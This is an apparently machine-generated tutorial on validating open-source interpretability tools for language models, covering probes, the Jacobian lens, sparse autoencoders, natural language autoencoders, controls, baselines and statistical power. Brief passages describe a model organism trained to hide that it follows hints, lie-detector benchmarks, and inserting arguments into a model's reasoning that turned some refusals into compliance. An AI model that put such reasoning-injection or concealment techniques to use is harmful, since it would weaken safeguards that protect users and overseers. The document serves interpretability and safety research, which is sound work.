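# How to validate open-source tools that measure what language models represent internally

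## What the tools measure and what a validation must show

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, which hold information that may never appear in the text it writes. Interpretability tools are programs that turn these numbers into something a person can read, such as a score, a list of words or a sentence. Many are open source, so anyone can download the code and run it on a model whose weights are public. Validating a tool means gathering evidence that its output is true of the model, and much of the difficulty is that people mean different things by "true of the model".

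A competent model continues the prompt "The capital of the country that makes champagne is" with "Paris". The word "France" occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. The model may first derive France and then its capital, or it may just have learned an association between champagne, capitals and Paris. The output is the same either way, so finding out which happened requires looking inside the model.

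### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms what is at one position and often does the work of retrieving facts. Neither replaces the vector. Each one reads it, computes something and adds the result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

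$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the incoming vector and $h'_\ell$ is that vector once attention has added its part. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Since the layers only ever add to it, the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus whatever the layers so far have written. After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. At the end of the champagne prompt, "Paris" has the highest score.

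An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. A ten-token prompt in a 32-layer model produces 320 of them, each typically thousands of numbers long. If the model does use France as an intermediate step, some of these vectors should contain information about France after the model has processed "champagne" and before it has computed the answer "Paris".

How would a vector hold France? The simplest scheme would reserve one number for it, a neuron that goes up whenever France is relevant. That mostly fails: single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, recount. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model encodes more concepts than its vectors have numbers, so that the concepts have to share. Each concept then gets a direction in the space of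 activations, nearly but not exactly at right angles to the others. The linear representation hypothesis, in its strong form, states that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions,

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

in which $\phi_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly that concept is present. If France has a direction, projecting an activation onto it measures how much France is there, and adding more of it pushes the model towards French answers.

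Barez and colleagues find support for a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which models represent some concepts as single directions. Linear classifiers and single-direction edits succeed for many concepts, but other researchers have found representations that no single direction captures. The survey treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation and warns that a direction that controls a behaviour may not be the only place where the model encodes it.

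### Four families of reading tools

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled activations, such as a few thousand activations each labelled with the country its prompt implies. They use it to test whether a property chosen in advance is decodable, meaning that some method can recover it from the activations.

A lens converts an activation into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. The logit lens does this by applying the unembedding early. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) first multiplies the activation by a matrix that captures the activation's average first-order effect on the model's present and future outputs. The resulting list shows which single words the activation disposes the model to produce.

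A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild activations from a few features in a large dictionary. It shows which features are active in a given activation, but someone still has to work out what each feature stands for.

The most recent tools describe activations in sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) pairs a model that turns an activation into text with one that rebuilds the activation from that text. An oracle suits a specific question, such as "which country is this about?", while an NLA suits the open question of what the activation holds.

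These designs fail in different ways. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic paper that introduced NLAs, points out that probes and SAEs are simple operations with presumably little capacity to make things up. The describing half of an NLA is a full language model, which could in principle infer things that the activation does not encode. If an NLA description of the champagne prompt mentions France, the activation may have encoded France, or it may have encoded only champagne and the describing model inferred the country. The simpler tools carry less of this risk, but they cover less. A probe finds only what someone thought to label, a basic lens finds only concepts with a one-token name, and an SAE's dictionary can have unpredictable gaps.

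These tools only read activations. To test how informative a reading is, researchers also edit activations. In ablation, they remove a component or direction and measure what changes. In activation patching, they replace activations in one run with those from another, such as a run on a different prompt. In steering, they add a chosen direction to change the model's behaviour.

### Four claims that sound alike

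Suppose someone runs a J-lens on the champagne prompt, finds "France" at the top of the list in the middle layers, and writes that the model represents France. That can mean that France is decodable, that the lens readout is correct, that the model uses France to reach the answer "Paris", or, if someone has just made an edit, that the edit put France there. Evidence for one of these claims is often no evidence for another.

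Decodability is the easiest to establish. The tool must identify the implied country on prompts it has never seen, and do so clearly better than it does on activations that carry no information about the country. But the word "champagne" alone implies France, so a probe trained on prompts like the champagne one could score perfectly by detecting wine. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic paper that introduced the J-lens, when they built probes for the unspoken step in questions of this kind. They averaged activations over prompts that imply the same intermediate through different cues and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. For France, that would mean using champagne, the Eiffel Tower and the Bastille as cues, and asking for the currency,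 the language and the capital.

Checking whether a tool's readout is correct requires cases where someone already knows the answer. A positive control is a case where the content is certainly present, so a working tool must find it. A null baseline is the score the tool gives when there is nothing to find. Tools have both missed content that was present and reported content that was absent. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, the model continued a passage and broke its lines at about the right column, which requires tracking the number of characters, yet no number appeared anywhere in the J-lens readout. When they asked the model for the count, numbers appeared at twenty positions. A J-lens list without "France" on it is therefore weak evidence that France is absent. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language companion to the NLA paper, reports that for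 a couplet about a carrot, the NLA produced a description quoting "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase found nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observe that such inventions usually fit the theme even when the specifics are false, but a validation has to check the specifics too. "A question about the capital of Italy" would fit the theme of the champagne prompt but name the wrong country.

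To show that the model uses its representation of France, someone has to change that representation and check whether the answer changes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the J-lens work, compares a readout that is only correlated with the answer to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. The researchers therefore took prompts about France and made the same edit each time, swapping the J-lens direction for France with the one for China. The answers for capital, language, continent and currency became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. A successful swap on the champagne question would likewise change "Paris" to "Beijing". Over 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, Gurnee and colleagues found that such a swap made the expected new answer the top one in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude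 Opus 4.5. The failed swaps are hard to interpret, because the model may have taken another route to the answer, or the J-lens direction may have missed the representation the model was using.

Their experiment with Spanish passages shows that information can be decodable from a model without the model using that representation in a given task. The word "Spanish" showed up in the J-lens at similar rates whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, continue the passage or spot a foreign sentence in it. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish. The model still takes account of the language when it continues the text, but it doesn't rely on the particular representation that the lens reads. A claim about use is always about a particular representation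 in a particular task, and "the model uses France" specifies neither. Probing alone can't establish such a claim. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a practical survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes probing as measuring how predictable a label is from an internal vector, to be followed by causal tests of whether the model needs that information.

Finally, some claims are about how a representation changes. If "champagne" is replaced with "sake" in the prompt, the readout should change from France to Japan. To attribute that change to the edit, researchers need readings from before and after it, taken with the same tool and settings. They also need a comparison edit that should not change the country, such as replacing "makes champagne" with "produces champagne". If the readout changes as much after the comparison edit, it was tracking the wording rather than the country.

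Edits to training are harder to interpret because training changes the activations themselves. If "France" drops down the list after fine-tuning, the model may represent France less, or a lens fitted to the old model may no longer work as well on the new one. Anthropic compared a pretrained model with its assistant-trained version on a message from a user who mentions a dangerous dose of medication without seeming to notice the danger. "WARNING" appeared in the J-lens while the assistant-trained model was still reading the message, but only once the reply began in the pretrained model. Attributing this difference to the training assumes that the lens works about equally well on both models. Even a real change in what a model represents does not show that the model uses that content.

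### The open-source stock in late 2026

Some of the available software gives researchers access to a model's activations. TransformerLens loads open-weight models into a common format and lets a researcher read and overwrite their internal values. NNsight extends the PyTorch library for the same purpose and can run experiments on large models hosted on remote machines. The newest is interp-engine, which Lin announced in August 2026 (*Introducing: interp-engine*) as the software behind Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model internals. It lets researchers read or edit a model at 34 standardised points, which have the same names across architectures from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. Its developers compared its outputs with those of other engines on more than 50 models and found that some of the other engines produced wrong outputs.

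SAELens is a community-maintained library for training and loading SAEs, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is a large set of ready-made feature dictionaries. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of every size of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and includes tools for the chat versions. Besides SAEs, it contains transcoders, which learn to predict a model component's output from its input through sparse features. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* describes a library that uses transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which are partial maps of the steps from prompt to output. Users can also change a feature's value to see whether the output changes. The library started with small models such as Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b.

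The J-lens code came out with the paper in July 2026. According to its documentation, *jacobian-lens*, it is an unmaintained reference implementation that takes no contributions, so in practice others do the upkeep. Neuronpedia soon offered fitted lenses for 36 open models, the largest of them Llama 70B, as free downloads under a permissive licence. Two months before the J-lens code came out, Anthropic had released NLA training code and trained NLAs for several open models. NLAs take much more computing power to train. The main training phase for an NLA on Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Neuronpedia hosts demonstrations of most of these tools, so trying the champagne prompt on a J-lens requires no programming.

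### What openness adds, and where it stops

The J-lens is a good example of how outsiders use an open tool, because many of them began working on it within months. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a contribution by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, that independently replicates some findings on an open-weight model. *JLence* is a from-scratch reproduction that runs on a single Mac, with Qwen and Gemma models of up to 9 billion parameters. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* is also useful because its author checked the implementation first. With the Jacobian set to the identity matrix, the code gave exactly the logit lens, as it should, and its gradients matched a direct numerical estimate to within about one part in a million. These checks make a programming error a less likely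 explanation, but the failure could still be due to the method or to GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

People have also altered the tool. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied the unmodified fitting code to models that run the same layers repeatedly. The usual target, the model's final state, gave unusable readouts in these models, and the researchers had to define other targets before interventions along the lens directions had the predicted effects. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) proposes building the lens from only the pairs of token positions where the Jacobian is largest, on the theory that the rest is noise. Others have tried to make the tool fail. A commenter on Nanda's public review, *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, describes running a released lens through a detection test with criteria fixed in advance. The test used a model organism,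 which is a model deliberately trained to have a known hidden property, in this case silently following hints.

A published result also gives later users something to check their own results against. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports four wrong attempts at the conventions for computing the lens. All four produced plausible numbers, and only a comparison with a published lens revealed the mistakes.

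Outsiders cannot run these tools on closed models because they have no access to the activations, and some of the best-known results are about closed models. Gurnee and colleagues worked by default on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the main NLA evaluations used three other Claude models. Outsiders can test the same methods on Qwen or Gemma, but success or failure there may not carry over to Claude. Neuronpedia found that swaps on smaller models easily overshoot unless the user restricts them to fewer layers. Its staff also tried a community-trained NLA for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. It picked up simple concepts surprisingly well, but they could not reproduce the rhyme planning that the NLA paper reports for Claude Opus 4.6. Access to a closed model's outputs does not solve the problem either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that one of their experiments on Opus 4.6, which tested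 whether the model picks even numbers when a prompt rewards them, appears not to replicate through Anthropic's public interface because it is sensitive to sampling settings. Someone who doubts that Qwen uses France as an intermediate step can fit a lens, swap in China and check the result, but they depend on Anthropic to run the same experiment on Claude.

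## Checking the software and calibrating the measurement

A lens fitted to Qwen prints a ranked list of words whether or not the code reads the right activations. Probes and steering experiments also usually return a plausible number and no error message when something is wrong. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six failures of this kind, each of which first looked like a finding. All six come from one author's research programme on how models decide to refuse requests, which used four open-weight models (OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B). Each failure is documented on only one or two of these models, and the list includes only mistakes that someone noticed, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. But the causes are mechanical, and anyone can check whether their own setup is vulnerable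 to them.

Validation starts with checking the software, because a measurement taken on a faulty copy of a model doesn't describe the original. The next steps are a positive control, a null baseline and a calculation of how many samples are needed to detect the effect.

### Reproducing the original model

Software that reads activations either rebuilds a model in its own code or wraps the original code, which for most open models is the version in Hugging Face's Transformers library. TransformerLens used to rebuild models, and *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) explains that each new one could introduce a discrepancy. The current release wraps the original code instead.

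Wrapping has a weakness too, because the original code can change. Since version 4.54 of the library, Qwen and Llama layers have returned their activations directly instead of inside a tuple. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports that this caused silent bugs in many experiments. Code that took the first item of the tuple to get the activations for every prompt in the batch now gets only those for the first prompt. Dumas's library, nnterp, caught the change on the first day because it tests each model as it loads. Its tests include checks that the outputs have the expected shapes, that attention weights sum to 1 and that an intervention changes the output. Dumas presents these as sanity checks, which a subtle bug can still pass.

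The basic test is to run the same tokens through both versions of the model and compare the logits, the scores the model gives to each token in its vocabulary. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* gives typical margins. In 32-bit precision, the largest difference is usually below 0.00005, and anything from 0.0001 up is suspicious. In the coarser bfloat16 format, differences of up to 0.01 are normal. Repeating the comparison in 64-bit precision shows whether a small discrepancy comes from rounding or a bug, because rounding error shrinks about a hundred-million-fold while a discrepancy caused by a bug stays the same size. The way to locate a bug is to start with a one-token prompt and compare the two versions layer by layer until they first disagree. Common causes include a scaling factor that Gemma models apply to their token vectors and a missing cap on the logits.

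Mixture-of-experts models need a looser numerical tolerance. They send each token to a few of many sub-networks, so a tiny numerical error can send a token to a different one, and the two runs then perform different computations. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* suggests using higher precision and unprocessed weights for these models.

The formula for the residual stream left out a rescaling step called normalization. For some analyses, TransformerLens can merge this step's scale into the weights that follow it and subtract certain averages. The model's predictions stay the same, but its logits no longer match Hugging Face's. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends the merged weights for the logit lens and the raw weights for any comparison with the original, so it makes sense to do the comparison first. The Tuned Lens tutorial turns merging off for a tuned lens,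 which adds a learned correction at each layer, because the lens already applies the final normalization itself.

One of Reblitz-Richardson's failures came from normalization. The aim was to find out how much each attention head contributes to the direction associated with refusal. Since layers only ever add to the residual stream, the contributions of all heads, all MLPs and the original token vector have to sum to what is there. On OLMo-3 they summed to 3.05 times as much. Llama and Qwen normalize a vector before it enters a block and add the block's output as it is. OLMo-3 has a reordered design, which normalizes the output before adding it:

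$$\mathrm{norm}(x) = \frac{\gamma}{\mathrm{rms}(x)} \odot x,$$

where $x$ is the block's raw output, $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ is its typical size and $\gamma$ is a learned scale for each dimension. The attribution code had used the raw output, which on this model is about three times too large.

A total of 3.05 should have stopped the analysis, but the programme's automatic check only required a total of at least 0.90. The corrected analysis accepted only totals between 0.90 and 1.10, and multiplied each head's contribution by the same $\gamma/\mathrm{rms}(x)$ that the model applies to the whole. This scaling brought the total to 0.9999 and raised the share of refusal attributed to the MLPs from 23% to 38%.

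Reblitz-Richardson's published work contained a related error. An earlier paper had reported a 7- to 15-fold difference in fragility between early and late layers, but this shrank to about twofold once the measurements accounted for how large activations are at each layer. The calibration routine did not catch the error. Someone found it when rereading the results after publication.

Checking that the logits match won't detect a wrong prompt, because both versions receive the same wrong tokens. Instruction-tuned models expect a chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, ran eight such models with and without their templates on prompts that invite a model to talk about itself. Disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" appeared in 53% of responses with the template and 36% without it. Claims to feel or experience something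 appeared in 1% with the template and 15% without it. Without the template, the tuned model's activations lay only 38% of the way along the line from the base model's average activation to the tuned model's average with the template. Someone who forgets the template may therefore be measuring something closer to the base model than to the assistant people use.

Adding special tokens twice is also a mistake. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warns that templates already contain the special tokens a model needs, so a tokenizer that adds its own will duplicate them and make the model perform worse. Printing the token list for one prompt will show the duplicates.

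Steering experiments often compare new outputs with responses that other software produced earlier. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) includes a run with the steering strength set to zero and the model always outputting its top-scoring token. Any difference between that run and the earlier responses must come from the software.

### Positive controls and the width of a representation

A positive control should run exactly as the real experiment does, at the same layer and token position. For the champagne question, the control could be a prompt that names France. If the lens does not show "France" for that prompt, the absence of "France" from the champagne reading is uninformative.

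Reblitz-Richardson's clearest failure shows why the position has to match. The programme tested whether the refusal direction lies within the model's representation of moral content. It built a small subspace from three directions derived from texts with moral content, then scored other directions by the fraction of their length that falls inside it. As a positive control, it scored held-out moral directions. At the last token before OLMo-3's reply, these scored 0.40 to 0.47, while the 95th percentile of the null baseline, random directions with the same spread as real activations, was 0.557. Directions known to be moral overlapped with the moral subspace less than some random ones did, so a low score for refusal could not show that it lacked moral content.

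The cause was that activations at that token vary in very few ways. The participation ratio measures this:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is an eigenvalue of the activations' covariance matrix and equals the variance along one principal direction. If the eigenvalues are 8, 1 and 1, the square of their sum is $10^2 = 100$ and the sum of their squares is $64 + 1 + 1 = 66$. The ratio is 100/66, so the activations have an effective dimension of about 1.5, even though they vary along three directions. Three equal eigenvalues would give exactly 3.

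At the last token before OLMo-3's reply, the ratio was 14.7. In a space with $D$ equally important dimensions, a random direction has on average $3/D$ of its squared length inside any given three-dimensional subspace, so the typical score is about $\sqrt{3/D}$. For 14.7 dimensions that is 0.45, which matches the positive control's score. For 4,096 dimensions it would be 0.03, and a score of 0.45 would be striking. The other three models had similarly low ratios at the corresponding token, between roughly 9 and 13.

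Reblitz-Richardson recommends recording the participation ratio wherever a direction is extracted, and not running this kind of overlap test at a position where the positive control falls below the null. The researcher can instead move to another token, such as one in the request itself, or directly compare two directions that are both defined at the narrow position. Researchers should not use the ratio alone to decide whether to run the test, because GPT-OSS-20B was also narrow at its decision token, yet the positive control beat the null there, by 0.53 to 0.48.

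The ratio also needs care, because small samples make it too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that under fairly mild assumptions the usual estimate follows

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{estimated}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}},$$

where $P$ is the number of inputs and $Q$ the number of activation dimensions recorded. With 64 texts and 4,096 dimensions, a position whose true ratio is 40 would come out at about 24. This is a practical problem. Reblitz-Richardson's early rule was to distrust any position below 30, and with 64 samples some perfectly healthy positions read 22 to 29. The later rule compares each position with other tokens in the same texts, and with the same data after shuffling each dimension separately, which preserves the variances but destroys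 the correlations. Chun and colleagues offer a corrected estimator, which leaves out the terms where an input or a dimension is paired with itself.

Positive controls matter most when the result is negative, because they show whether the test could have detected an effect. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight open-weight models and asked each model whether anything about its computation had changed. The models did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.5007. AUROC here is the probability that a real alteration gets a higher score than a sham one, so 0.5 is chance. A model fine-tuned to report such alterations identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs on the same test, which shows that the test could register correct reports. A linear probe also detected the alterations from the activations, with 95.8% accuracy in one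 model and 75% in another, so there was a change to report.

A tool that scores near-perfectly on a positive control with a strong signal may still miss a weak one. Several controls of different strengths are better because they provide a scale for interpreting the real measurement.

### Null baselines

A null baseline is useful only if it differs from the real experiment in just the factor being tested. Ferrara used sham runs, putting the same question to an unaltered model. Without them, a model that always answers "yes, something changed" would appear to detect every alteration. The design also includes random alterations meant to disrupt the model about as much as the real ones, because a model might detect damage in general rather than the specific change. Ferrara fully achieved that match on only one model.

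A random baseline can have an effect of its own. In Maczan's steering experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, adding a random direction scaled to the length of the disclaimer direction lowered the disclaimer rate by 25 percentage points, while subtracting the disclaimer direction lowered it by only 10. The 10-point drop is therefore no evidence that the direction is related to disclaimers in this model, although adding the disclaimer direction did raise the rate by 30 points. A null baseline should be a distribution built from many random draws, because a single draw can't show how unusual the 25-point drop was.

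The null can also be so high that almost no result could exceed it. This happened in Reblitz-Richardson's moral-subspace test on Qwen, at a different token position. To make the random directions realistic, the programme drew them to match the covariance of the model's activations. But a single dimension held 59% of Qwen's variance. Nearly every random direction pointed along it, as did the moral directions, and the 95th percentile of the null reached 0.92 out of 1. On Llama, one dimension held 32% of the variance. Such outliers, called massive activations, are well known in both model families.

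A null close to its maximum is a warning that one dimension may be dominating the measurement. The fix is to divide each dimension by its standard deviation, leaving out the tokens where the outliers arise, and then recompute the directions and the null. This raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 for Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 for Llama. It did not change the verdict for OLMo-3, which served as a check because it has no dominant dimension.

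Rescaling can also flatten real differences between dimensions. In one refusal test, the refusal direction scored above its controls after rescaling (0.20 against 0.10), but well below them when the dominant dimensions were deleted instead (0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55). When the two corrections disagree like this, we cannot tell from the data which is right, so Reblitz-Richardson advises measuring at another position or with another prompt format.

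### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis identified brain regions whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

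*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a worse form. Its demonstration runs 300 film reviews through BERT, an early language model, with every weight set at random. At the usual 5% significance threshold, many components of the activations correlate with whether a review is positive, and a simple probe predicts this better than chance. A correction for multiple tests would probably remove these correlations. A harder problem is that an untrained network can also produce large effects that remain significant after every such correction. Other researchers have obtained convincing-looking results from random networks with probes, sparse autoencoders and causal methods.

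The direct remedy is to run the whole analysis again on copies of the network with random weights. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the trained model and $T^{(b)}$ the score on random copy $b$ out of $B$, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

Comparing a trained model with 20 random copies is enough to get a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is 1/21. In a test with 100 random copies of BERT, sentiment probes on the trained model beat guessing at every layer, but their results did not differ significantly from those of probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, the results differed significantly only in the middle layers. On the small model Pythia-160m, a probe for the coordinates of named places explained about 45% of the variance using only the input vectors. Adding random layers reduced this to about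 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly above 45%.

A random network does so well because it scrambles its input without destroying the information that distinguishes one input from another. Each token still has its own vector, and "wonderful" can still be told apart from "dreadful", so chance is the wrong comparison. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested a method that looks for concepts in a model's individual dimensions and found average scores of 0.60 to 0.68 on three untrained language models, where chance is 0.5. The trained versions scored 0.76 to 0.84. The averages overstate what the untrained models contained. Of 175 candidate features, none reached the method's threshold in two of the untrained models, and only 11 did in the third.

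When a trained model scores clearly higher than its random copies, the architecture, the input tokens and the flexibility of the tool cannot explain the score on their own. The comparison does not rule out other explanations. For example, a probe that detects wine instead of France would also pass, because a trained model has learned to associate champagne with Bordeaux. Passing also does not show that the model uses the information.

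A failed comparison is also easy to misread. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) ran probes on a network that designs molecules. The probes did almost as well on an untrained copy for every property. For how drug-like a molecule is, they scored 0.581 on the untrained copy and 0.586 on the trained network. Only the trained network can design good molecules, so training must have changed something. The right conclusion was that these probes don't detect that change.

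Different randomizations test different things. Randomizing all the weights tests whether training contributed anything. Randomizing all but the trained input vectors, as in the place-name experiment, isolates what the later layers add. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe can fit noise. Probe validation also uses control tasks, and for SAEs, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes controls by which part of the procedure they remove.

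*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls beating a random network a low bar. It proposes going further by treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the model the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. They would then report the uncertainty and test the result against specific alternatives. This matters because several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. For example, suppose a tiny network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. The network still works when B is deleted, which suggests that A does the job, but deleting A instead favours B by the same reasoning. More data of the same kind can't settle the question, but setting each unit to 1 in turn while the input is 0 can, because it shows that either unit can drive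 the output by itself.

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leaves this problem open. The random-network comparison doesn't depend on solving it and takes little enough compute to be routine. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

### Enough samples to see the effect

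A tool that passes all these checks can still miss an effect because there are too few prompts. Statistical power is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. The minimum detectable effect turns this around: *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines it as the smallest difference that an experiment can reliably tell from noise. For comparing two proportions, *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) gives a standard formula. With the usual 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, it comes to

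$$\text{smallest detectable difference} \approx 2.8\,\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples per condition and $p$ the average proportion. Suppose a lens finds the right country about half the time, and someone wants to know whether rewording the prompts changes that. With 20 prompts per condition, the smallest detectable difference is 44 percentage points. With 200 it is 14. Halving it always takes four times as many prompts.

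Sampling several responses to each prompt can help when the outcome is generated text. In an example that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* takes from Miller (2024), this reduced the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. Repeated sampling doesn't help with a reading taken while the model processes a fixed prompt, because the activations are the same every time, apart from rounding differences.

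Small samples are most misleading when the count is zero. Reblitz-Richardson inserted text into the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B to argue that a harmful request was acceptable, and none of seven refusals turned into compliance. The usual bootstrap method, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, gave an interval of zero width because resampling seven zeros produces only zeros. A rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the true rate at $3/n$, here 43%, but it is rough for samples this small, and an exact one-sided calculation gives 35%. In a later run with texts of graded strength, the strongest turned six of ten refusals into compliance.

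A negative result should therefore come with the size of effect it rules out. For example, Ferrara's equivalence test on 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs put any advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points of AUROC.

Sometimes no feasible sample is large enough to give a useful estimate. Reblitz-Richardson tried to measure what share of an intervention's effect on refusal in Llama ran through a particular subspace. The intervention added harmful content to requests that the model already refused 83% to 100% of the time, so its total effect was close to zero. Dividing by that effect to get the share gave a meaningless result, with a confidence interval from −2.3 to 4.9. A calculation on saved data showed that no feasible number of extra prompts would narrow the interval enough. The programme dropped the planned rerun and instead tested removing harmful content, because the refusal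 rate had room to fall.

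## Validating a linear probe

A linear probe trained on a model's activations to detect whether a prompt implies France will often label more than 95% of held-out prompts correctly. Validating the probe mostly means finding out what else could have produced that score.

### Building the probe

Errors in the labels limit every later step of validation. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, checked part of a published benchmark for lie detectors. The benchmark counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly under harmless phrasings. An automated check disputed the labels of 34% of the answers marked as lies and 13% of those marked honest. If the check was right, even a perfect lie detector would have scored badly on this benchmark.

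The researcher also has to choose a token position and a layer. The usual position is the last token, because attention only brings in information from earlier tokens, so only the last position can draw on the whole text. Averaging over tokens is a common alternative. To choose a layer, researchers often train a separate probe at each one and compare them. Choosing the layer with the highest score on the test texts inflates that score, because the highest of, say, 32 noisy scores is partly due to luck. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this with nested cross-validation, which chooses the layer using only training data and then scores the probe on held-out texts.

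The classifier is usually logistic regression. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, write it as

$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h-\mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\mu$ is the average training activation and $w$ holds one weight for each number in the activation. Training adjusts $w$ until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The result is a direction in activation space. The further an activation lies along $w$, the higher the probability that its prompt implies France.

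Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 numbers, so $w$ has 4,096 weights. With fewer training prompts than weights, a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Only the score on held-out texts is informative. For the France probe, the held-out texts should also use different cues from the training prompts, so that the probe can't score well just by detecting mentions of champagne.

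### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may do well on held-out texts because the probe, rather than the model, has learned the task. If an activation preserves which word it came from, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any labelling of words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure this. It uses ELMo, an early language model, and part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "cat" might count as an adverb wherever it occurs. ELMo never learned these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. The proposed measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

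| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the large MLP can memorise almost any tagging, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Shrinking the hidden layer made the MLP more selective while barely reducing its accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not improve selectivity.

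Selectivity also changes the comparison with an untrained model. On ELMo's second layer, a linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy, barely above the 96.3% it reached on an untrained network running on ELMo's word vectors, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and only 20.6 on the untrained network. Word identity was harder to recover from the trained layer, so the probe had less opportunity to succeed there by memorising.

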